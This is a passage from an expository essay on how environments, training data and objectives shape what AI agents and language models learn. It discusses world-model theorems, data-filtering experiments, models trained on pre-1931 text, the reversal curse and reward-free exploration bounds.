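The objective still limits what the agent must learn. Under the theorem, the container agent must know what causes gusts and tides, because these affect its reward, but it does not need to know anything about fish. The fishing agent must know about both the tide and the fish. Changing conditions would therefore lead both agents to learn about the tide and its causes, but their knowledge would still differ.

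### New conditions and new goals

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals. In their example, the state has two parts, X and Y, and X causes Y within the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the transition probabilities, which are how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. But almost any such probabilities are equally compatible with Y causing X.

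In the harbour, X could be fog and Y a halt to the ferries. Suppose there is fog in 20% of hours, and the ferries stop in 90% of foggy hours and 5% of clear ones. When the ferries are not running, there is fog 82% of the time. Now suppose a strike stops the ferries. Because fog stops the ferries, the probability of fog is still 20%. If halting the ferries caused fog, it would be 82%. The agent's records fit both accounts, so an agent planning a lift that is unsafe in fog needs to know which one causes the other. It did not need to know this when only its goals changed.

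If one of the agent's actions could stop the ferries, the transition probabilities would already include the effect of stopping them on the fog. Richens and colleagues accept that these probabilities contain some causal information, but leave open how much of it an agent with many goals must have. The extra knowledge is also about causes among the variables that affect utility, so an agent that adapts to every change but only moves containers could still know less about fish than an agent that takes on goals of every kind.

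### Agents that must work out where they are

In both theorems, the observer learns about the environment by giving the agent different inputs, either goals or descriptions of what has changed. Yamin and colleagues study agents that aren't told which environment they are in and have to infer it from experience.

Suppose an operator puts an agent in one of two harbours, whose cranes have their buttons wired in opposite ways. At the same berth and with the same goal, the agent should press the left button in one harbour and the right button in the other. Any agent that does well in both must reach that berth with different things in its memory. Yamin and colleagues give a lower limit for this difference on a scale from 0, where the contents of memory are equally likely in both harbours, to 1, where they never coincide. The limit is 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one term for each harbour:

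η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

ε is the maximum amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible, and ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the berth. g is the penalty for the wrong button, and γᵗ discounts that penalty for the t steps it takes to reach the berth. If ε = 0.4, ρ = 0.8, γᵗ = 0.5 and g = 10, each η is 0.1 and the difference in memory must be at least 0.8.

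The agent can forget any difference between the harbours that doesn't affect which action is best. If the two harbours have different fish but need the same crane movements, the result doesn't require the container agent's memory to distinguish them. The result also doesn't require the memory to contain the transition probabilities. Yamin and colleagues recover these probabilities by adding probe goals, whose values depend on what happens at the next step, and assuming the memory is good enough to predict the value of every action for every probe.

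### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but with some tradeoffs.

An agent that knows nothing about the environment can toss a coin for every either-or goal and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, because it picks the better option half the time. The extension to agents that choose at random therefore requires a failure rate below one half, whereas the original theorem allows any rate below 1. The bound is also looser. For a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for an agent that never chooses at random.

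The result for hidden states applies even to an agent whose observations are always the same. This is possible because the goals used in the proof set no deadline for getting the crane into position. An agent that moves at random will get there eventually, and each fast lift will jam with the usual probability. The only decision that matters is the opening bet. The agent can get that right without ever finding out where it is, and it might achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

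This works only if the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they refer to observations, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent lost reward for taking longer, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to reach a state. Real agents usually face time limits, and many receive rewards based on what they or their operators can observe, so the extension covers fewer practical cases than its title suggests.

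### Whether this means the environment decides

The theorems could be taken to show that the environment determines what agents know. If two agents in the same harbour both succeed at all sufficiently long goals, they must encode nearly the same transition probabilities, whatever their architecture or training, because there is only one set of true probabilities.

But the theorem depends mainly on the requirement that the agent succeed at all these goals. The observer learned how often the crane jams by giving the agent goals about jams. To learn how the fish move, the observer would need to give the agent goals about fish, and the agent would have to be good at achieving them. The container agent and the fishing agent have only one reward each, so they may not meet this condition for anything outside their own work. As with value equivalence, the set of adequate models narrows towards the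 true one only as the agent faces more varied demands. The theorem also covers only the states in the observer's description of the environment, so if that description leaves out the fish, success at every goal doesn't show that the agent knows anything about them.

Richens and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal up to depth n; they state the theorem that way for simplicity. For each transition, the proof uses only a small family of goals that differ in the threshold k. An observer who halves the range of possible thresholds with each question needs about five questions for 25 lifts.

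Cifuentes uses much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, like those in the experiment, and shows that the error still shrinks in proportion to log n / n. By contrast, an either-or goal about 20 lifts covers every possible order of jams and successful lifts, more than a million in all. If an agent would rather bet on three successful lifts in a row than on a single jam, but would rather bet on a single jam than on four successful lifts in a row, its choices imply a probability of a jam between about 0.28 and 0.32.

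Learning a few simple tasks could therefore give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to perform any other task in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest this as a reason why models trained on many tasks sometimes succeed at tasks they never trained on. Two agents could also train on different sets of tasks and still need the same world model. But the tasks, however simple, have to cover every part of the environment, because recovering the full model means repeating the questions for every transition. The objective matters less as an agent's goals cover more of the world, and a single goal may cover little of it, even if the goal is long.

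An agent need not use the model that an observer can recover from its policy. *Math for AI safety* adds that the causal theorem does not show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.

The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with a good model might plan badly and fail at many goals. Its choices would then be a poor guide to what it knows, and a probe of its internal activity might do better. If the agent instead plans well using a mistaken model, the procedure recovers its mistakes, such as a false belief that the north crane jams on half its lifts, because the agent acts on them.

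### When an environment favours modelling

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how world models evolved in animals. Other theories rely on particular features of the environment, such as uncertain food supplies or complex societies. In the explanation Richens and colleagues propose, simple tasks such as choosing between two places to go would be enough, if the animal had to get them right without repeated attempts.

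Ruthenis, in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, starts from the environment instead and asks when an agent could manage without a world model. Such an agent might store situations with a good response to each. In a new situation, it could find the most similar stored ones and adapt their responses. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the agent has a stored example close enough to each situation it meets.

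According to this argument, a stored response works only when the situation is close enough to the example it was stored for. If a typical situation is too far from the nearest example, even when the agent has spread its examples as widely as its memory allows, stored responses will usually fail. Training or evolution will then favour an agent that estimates the actual state of the environment and works out a response to it.

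The number of examples an agent needs can grow very quickly with the number of conditions that matter. Suppose a situation has 12 yes-or-no conditions, and a stored response still works if any one of them changes. Each example then covers 13 of the 4,096 possible situations, so the agent needs at least 316 examples. With 20 conditions, it needs almost 50,000. An agent with more memory can put off needing a model, but not for long if its environment keeps adding conditions that matter.

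The argument is informal. It describes a pressure on agents, while the theorems prove what every successful agent must have. Ruthenis also doesn't claim that this pressure would make an agent search for ways to achieve a goal, since the agent might get from its estimate of the state to an action by some simpler calculation.

The hardest part is defining what makes two situations similar. Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that has just been created. Rearranging all the distant galaxies would hardly affect what it should do next, while replacing its human creators with aliens, a far smaller physical change, would affect almost everything it should do. Physical resemblance is therefore the wrong measure, and Ruthenis doesn't know what the right one would be.

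Any suitable measure would have to depend on the agent's goal as well as its environment. If two mornings have the same wind and tide but different water temperatures, the container agent can treat them much the same, while the fishing agent may need to choose different fishing grounds. In the same harbour, the fishing agent could need to learn a model, while the container agent might need only a few hundred stored responses.

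## What the environment and the training data make available to learn

During pretraining, a language model learns from a fixed body of text, so researchers can test the data's influence directly. They keep the training objective the same, change the text, and check what the model no longer learns.

### Leaving out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch and left some specialized biology out of the training text for all but one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, or about one document in twelve. A looser filter passed those documents to a second program, which kept the ones it rated harmless. To keep the amount of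 training equal, the researchers used a little of the remaining text twice for the filtered models.

| | Removed biology, options shown together | Removed biology, each answer rated alone | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

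Guessing would score 25% in the first three columns. The filtered models did no better than that when they rated each answer without seeing the others, but they scored about ten points above guessing when they saw all four options. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the full set. Some clues may have remained in the options. The models might also have worked out some answers from the ordinary biology they had read, and the scores can't separate these two explanations.

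The models' other knowledge hardly changed. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 1.7 points, even though the test includes some questions on virology and other topics close to the removed material.

### Leaving out single words

A filter that works on whole documents leaves stray sentences it was meant to remove in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

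Rathi and Radford tried to keep language models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier used context to mark each token as medical or not, so it could mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" without marking the rest of the page. One version of the filter replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder. Another left them for the model to read but did not train it to predict them.

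Rathi and Radford tested how well each filtered model predicted medical articles, then calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation if the filter replaced medical tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed whole documents. Their models follow a standard recipe in which the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the computation. The largest model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters under token filtering, and about 330 million under document filtering.

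Both filters had a greater effect on larger models. An ordinary model learns more medicine with extra size and training, but a model trained on filtered data has little medicine to learn from, so the gap between them grows. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences or the humanities. Their open-ended answers to medical questions were often fluent but nonsensical. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

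This trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, and the effect of filtering would then shrink again. In their tests, even a slight increase in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are larger but all the same size, so they can't show whether the trend continues.

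Linear probes could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in ordinary ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish text they were trained on from text they weren't. A researcher who ran only the first probe could easily have concluded that these models knew some medicine.

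### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can also filter training data by date. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier should contain no information about the Second World War, antibiotics or television soaps. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only causally. For example, a model playing an investor in 1928 might express unusual caution about shares without mentioning the 1929 crash.

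Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, as the largest of its kind they know of. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases.

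Luo and colleagues gave school science questions to some of these models and to two modern ones.

| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

GPT-2 XL beat a historical model almost five times its size, but these models differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of the data. In a better comparison, talkie's developers trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The modern model did much better on tests of knowledge, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

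Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes partly from the subjects that old books cover and partly from bad scans. In a separate experiment, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of ordinary scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Transcription errors can therefore make a fact hard to learn even when it appears in the original texts.

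The two filtering methods and talkie's twin give consistent results. Knowledge of single facts and whole domains depends most on the data, and it disappears when the text that contains it is left out. General abilities, such as following a passage or handling numbers, survive quite drastic changes to the text, presumably because almost any large collection of writing exercises them.

### Checking for later text

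A date cutoff does not reliably keep later information out of the training data. Libraries stamp old books, editors add introductions and footnotes, and catalogues list some modern works under the wrong year. Levine and colleagues also found that the most accurate modern transcription systems tend to insert modern facts into old pages.

One check measures how improbable a model finds descriptions of events from different years. If a model gives a description of b bytes the probability p, its surprisal is

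−log₂ p / b

bits per byte. A description of 100 bytes to which the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ has a surprisal of 1.5. Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's average surprisal rose after 1930, mostly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia, from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' surprisal rose after their cutoffs, while that of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fairly flat.

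*Lüshi-1840* (2026) gives a reason for caution about these curves. It describes a language model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 and tests it on later histories that narrate events year by year across the cutoff. The model's surprisal relative to a modern model's rose gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that make up most of its later training material end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Models without an 1840 cutoff also showed a rise, including one whose training collection contained one of the test histories. The curve therefore reflects how much text about each year a model was trained on, and sparse coverage of a period can look much like a cutoff.

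Direct questions can expose a leak more clearly. When a user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, but gave 1937 as the year he left office, eight years too early. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie rated a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A few leaked passages seem to have let it answer some questions about the war without changing its general picture of the century.

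Later stages of training can also bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers while training it to converse, and acknowledge that this inevitably influenced its behaviour. To guard against this, Luo and colleagues took their model's example answers from texts written before 1913 and allowed only words from the source passage or a short list of common words.

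### Later events and later discoveries

Events after the cutoff hadn't happened when the texts were written, so even the best possible reader could only have estimated their odds. For example, nothing in a library from 1930 settles who would win the 1936 election. Later discoveries are different because they often concern something that was already true and already affecting what people observed.

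Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model whose training data ended in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Gravity worked the same way in both years. By 1911, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and physicists knew that all bodies fall at the same rate. Both facts were in print, so if a model trained on that literature failed to discover general relativity, we couldn't simply blame missing data.

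Levine and colleagues report no such discovery by talkie. Their closest result concerns computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They showed their historical models a few Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones but slowly improved with size. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. All the correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

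GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, was designed more directly for scientific discovery. Its developer gave it extra training on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning to encourage discoveries. But according to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900. If a model built on that base proposed a twentieth-century idea, it might have learned the idea from that text rather than discovered it.

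Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He accepts that they are very good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof. General relativity is his main example, because Einstein had few observations to generalize from. If he's right, training a language model on more text from before 1911 would not help it invent the theory.

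Present historical models can't settle this, because they are weak at all kinds of reasoning. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Models much stronger than that learned to reason partly from modern text, so if a historical model fails, it may only be because it had too little training text to learn to reason well.

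### Inferring what no document says

Missing facts are easier to recover when a model only has to combine clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by training language models on the distances between an unnamed city and cities the models already knew. When asked afterwards, a model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning first.

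A few distances are enough in principle to identify the unnamed city. Suppose it is 340 km from London and 880 km from Berlin. Circles with these radii around the two cities cross in two places, one near Paris and the other in the North Sea. A third distance, 1,050 km from Madrid, rules out the point in the North Sea. None of the training documents name the city, so filtering out documents that name it would not remove the information needed to identify it.

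In another task, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, each flip provides on average only about 0.12 bits of evidence that the coin has this bias rather than being fair. Moving the odds from even to 100 to 1 therefore takes about 56 flips, each in its own document. Models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could also write out the function f and calculate its inverse.

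The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. The models are two years old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can infer. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn something that none of its training documents states.

The filtered models didn't manage anything comparable. Rathi and Radford's largest model had most of its biology intact but still scored near chance on medical exams. However, medicine contains many arbitrary facts, such as drug names and doses, that can't be inferred from biology, whereas three distances are enough to identify a city. The filtered models were also small, so these results don't rule out that a much larger model could reconstruct part of a missing subject from related ones.

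### Facts that leave no trace

Better inference raises the amount that a model can learn from the same data, but only up to a limit. Let F be a fact about the world, D the training data and M the trained model. If training uses only the data and random choices that have nothing to do with F, then

I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y provides about X. This is the data processing inequality. A better learner can bring the left side closer to the right side but never above it. (Facts that a developer builds into the model by hand, such as a tide table, count as part of D here.)

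Suppose someone deletes every mention of the tide from a harbour's records. The records still contain the height of each ship's deck, which rises and falls every 12 hours and 25 minutes. How much a learner gets from them depends on its ability. A poor learner treats the variation as noise. A better one finds the rhythm and predicts tomorrow's heights, and an excellent one that has read some astronomy elsewhere might realize that the moon causes the rhythm.

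If the north crane's colour affects nothing recorded, no learner can determine from these records whether the crane is green or grey. If Li and colleagues' observation function α gives the same result for a world with a green crane and a world with a grey one, nothing the network computes from that result can distinguish them. The model might still predict green because most cranes elsewhere in its data are green, which is weak evidence about this one. Without any such evidence, it can only guess.

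Better inference also makes differences between two agents' data matter less. The container agent sees decks rise, while the fishing agent sees when the fish feed. With poor inference they learn separate rules about decks and fish, but with good inference both could trace what they see to the tide and learn the same thing about it, even though they share no observations. Neither would know about anything that left no trace in its own records, which depend on where it goes.

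### When the agent's actions produce the data

In reinforcement learning, an agent's objective also affects which data it collects. An agent trained to move containers on a quay doesn't observe the fish beyond the breakwater, so it cannot learn how they behave, however well it reasons about what it does see.

A reward-seeking agent's experience can be very uneven even on the quay. Suppose it chooses one of ten berths to work at each day. On 95% of days it uses the berth with the best results so far, and on the rest it picks one of the ten at random. If the same berth stays best throughout, the agent works there on about 955 of 1,000 days and at each of the other berths on about five.

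A curiosity-driven agent is rewarded for trying things it has rarely tried, not for moving containers. Its bonus is usually proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried something before. As the bonus for one berth falls, the agent switches to berths with larger bonuses, so after 1,000 days it has worked at each berth about 100 times.

If a crane jams on 30% of lifts and each agent makes one lift a day, the agents' typical errors in estimating the probability of a jam are as follows.

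| | Favourite berth | Each other berth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking agent | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| Curiosity-driven agent | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The two agents had access to equally rich harbours. The reward-seeking agent's estimates for its favourite berth are three times as precise as the curious agent's, but its errors about the other nine are more than four times as large. If the operator closes the favourite berth, the curious agent will be much better at choosing another.

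A curious agent also collects biased data, and the bias depends on how the developer defines curiosity. An agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it sees could spend the year listening to radio static, because static never becomes predictable. It would collect a lot of data but learn almost nothing about the harbour. Basing the bonus on how rarely the agent has visited a situation avoids this problem, but in a large environment the agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice, so someone has to decide which situations count as the same.

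### The cost of preparing for every reward

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal has to gather experience that will serve any goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2020) work out how much experience this takes. Their agent first explores without a reward function. It then receives any number of reward functions and must produce a near-optimal policy for each without exploring further.

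The algorithm gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching one state, trains it to get there as often as possible, then does the same for the next state. By the end, the agent has sampled the actions in every state it can reach reasonably often. States it can hardly ever reach matter little, because they contribute little to the total reward under any policy.

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed is at most about

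H⁵S²A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. (The formula leaves out logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.) Once the agent has that many episodes, extra reward functions cost no further experience.

An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs less experience than one that must prepare for every possible reward. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the minimum experience needed in the two cases differs by a factor of S, the number of states. In a harbour with 1,000 states, preparing for every reward could take roughly 1,000 times as much experience as preparing for one.

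We can see where this factor comes from by looking at one action in one state. The agent tries it n times and records which state comes next. To plan for a single reward, it needs only a good estimate of the average of v(s′), as in a Bellman update. If the values lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

trials are enough to estimate the averages of N different value functions, all within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the error in these averages. For one function, N is 1 and the number of possible next states does not appear in the formula.

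Covering the extreme value functions, which give each next state a value of either 0 or 1, is enough to cover every value function. With S possible next states, there are 2^S extreme functions. The extra factor is the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to S. The table shows how many trials the formula requires for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Possible next states | One value function | Ten value functions | Every value function |
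|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 740 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 740 | 1,200 | 14,600 |
| 1,000 | 740 | 1,200 | 139,000 |

Learning enough for a few goals takes little more experience than learning enough for one. The formula requires about 880 trials for two value functions, one for containers and one for fish, which is 19% more than for one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm with the same property for whole environments, in which preparing for N known reward functions multiplies the experience needed by about log N. Preparing for every possible goal takes much more experience. Grimm and colleagues found the same pattern for models, since only a full set of independent value functions determines a model completely.

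These bounds describe the hardest possible environments, in which even an agent with one reward must try everything because any state might be the best. In an easier environment, an agent with one goal can skip much more exploration. If the container agent knows from the start that only the quay offers any reward, it never has to go past the breakwater.

The factor of S can also disappear when the environment has general laws. Wagenmaker and colleagues study linear environments, where d known features describe each action in each state, and rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. They prove that preparing for every reward takes at most about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, and that even a single known reward can require about d²H²/ε². Both bounds grow with d², and neither depends on the number of states. The harbour might have a million states, but if wind, tide and load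 explain them all, an agent that learns how these three work while pursuing one goal has learned most of what it needs for any other. The trolley with the same wiring at every berth was a simpler example.

### What the data leave to selection

The filtering experiments show that removing text can remove knowledge, but not that including the text is enough for a model to learn what it contains. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on all the documents that the strict filter would have removed, yet it correctly answered only 43% of the questions about them when shown the answer options and 36% without them. Some of these facts probably appeared too rarely in the training data, or the model was too small, for it to retain them.

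All these language models also had the same objective, which rewards predicting almost any text, whatever its subject. Comparing them can therefore show the effect of the data, but it reveals little about whether the objective matters. Rathi and Radford's second filter comes closest to separating the two effects. It kept medical words in the training text, so the model could use them to predict what followed, but the model was not trained to predict the medical words themselves. Models trained this way were also much worse at medicine than ordinary ones.

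## How the training objective selects from the same data

Two models trained on the same text, or two agents trained in the same environment, can learn different things if their objectives differ, because a training objective rewards only some knowledge. We can see this by working out how much knowing a single fact improves the score under each objective.

### The worth of a fact

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If knowing a fact raises this probability from p₀ to p₁ on a fraction f of all tokens, the fact is worth

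f × (ln p₁ − ln p₀)

nats per token. Suppose a fact matters for one token in a million and saves 5 nats there, which means making the right token about 150 times as probable. The fact is then worth 0.000005 nats per token. That is very little, but a useless fact can be worth as much as a vital one if it comes up as often and is as hard to guess.

Under reward, a fact is worth the amount by which knowing it raises the agent's expected reward. For a single decision, this is

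E[ maxₐ E(r | a, fact) ] − maxₐ E(r | a)

where r is the reward and a is the action. In the first term, the agent learns the fact and then chooses the best action. In the second, it chooses without knowing. If the same action is best whatever the fact turns out to be, the terms are equal and the fact is worth nothing.

Each day, the container agent decides whether to fit storm lashings, which it should do only if the probability of gusts is above 3/8. Suppose gusts come on 20% of days, and the agent could learn to read one of two barometers.

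| | Weak barometer | Strong barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a low reading | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of gusts after a low reading | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of gusts after a high reading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worth to a forecaster, in nats per day | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| Worth to the container agent, in reward per day | 0 | 0.25 |

The weak barometer improves the forecast but never brings the probability of gusts above 3/8, so the agent leaves the lashings off whatever the reading. The strong barometer changes the decision on a quarter of days. On those days the agent fits the lashings, which is worth 6 on average, compared with 5 for leaving them off.

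Higher stakes can make a fact less useful to an agent. If leaving the lashings off on a gusty day carried a penalty of 100, the agent should fit them whenever the probability of gusts was above about 3%. It would therefore fit them every day, and neither barometer would be of any use to it, though both would be as useful to a forecaster as before.

These figures measure only the incentive to learn. A network may lack a valuable fact because training never finds it, or keep a worthless one because keeping it carries no penalty.

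### Facts that models recalled in only one direction

Under next-token prediction, the worth of a fact also depends on word order. For a sentence that puts A before B, the model's log-probability is

log p(A, B) = log p(A) + log p(B | A)

so training improves the step from A to B. It never trains the step from B to A, although the laws of probability connect the two. If every document puts A first, being able to get from B to A is worth nothing.

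Language models in 2023 had this weakness. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and always after it in another. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
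|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had only appeared after the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model's size, the training settings and the amount of data did not help. Neither did including other facts in both orders, which might have let the model learn the general pattern.

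Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less certain because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model might have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without that kind of training had the same problem.

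When the statement "A is B" was in the prompt, the models could infer that B is A. GPT-4 could not go directly from Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name to her son's, but an observer could have identified the son by asking it for the mother of every celebrity and looking for her name among the answers.

### Changing which tokens the model predicts

If the objective causes the problem, a different prediction task should reduce it without adding new facts to the training data. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Factorization Curse* by hiding a random share of the tokens in each passage, from none to all of them, and training a model to predict the hidden tokens from the rest. The model sometimes has to predict names from descriptions as well as descriptions from names.

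They compared it with ordinary next-token prediction on three tasks. The first used arbitrary pairs of made-up token sequences, the second used biographies of 10,000 fictional people, and the third used passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Next token, forward | Next token, backward | Random hiding, forward | Random hiding, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
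| Made-up pairs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fictional biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The main comparison used a different network design for each objective, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used the same design for all of them. The benefit was much smaller on Wikipedia, where random hiding also reduced forward accuracy by some amount. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is a harder task, and on the biographies, backward recall was still improving long after forward recall had reached 100%.

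Hiding a fixed share of the tokens worked badly in both directions, scoring 21% and 22% on the made-up pairs. A long name may contain more tokens than the model ever has to fill in at once, so part of the answer is usually visible during training. Reversing every passage token by token didn't help either, because a question about a name needs the name's tokens in their normal order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the text while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved reverse recall. They argue that collecting more text would not have been enough, because most facts are rare and even trillions of tokens may state them in only one order.

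Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, use an objective very close to Kitouni and colleagues' random hiding. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out to explain why these models are less prone to the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) finds that they are still prone to it and gives three causes: the models break up names, their training data favour one order, and the data seldom spell out inverse relations. At least two of these causes lie in the data. An objective that trains both directions helps less if the data contain few good examples of one of them.

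Kitouni and colleagues also found a case in which the objective affected whether a model learned a skill. The model was given a shuffled list of links that formed several paths from one starting point, and had to write out the path to a given end. The list contained everything needed to solve the problem under both objectives, but the model scored 100% with random hiding and only 50% with next-token prediction, the same as choosing the first step at random. During next-token training, the model is always given the correct steps so far, so it can predict every step after the first by looking up the next link, and training does little to teach it how to find the right path.

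### What agents learn from reward alone

Agents trained on reward have no text to predict, so any knowledge they acquire must help them earn reward, be a by-product of something that does, or be carried through the network from its input. Three studies have looked for knowledge in such agents, but only one looked for knowledge the agent had little use for.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, such as making a pickaxe or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Its value function is a network that estimates the reward still to come. After the agent had trained for 10 billion steps, the researchers changed one thing at a time in what it observed and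 checked how the estimate changed.

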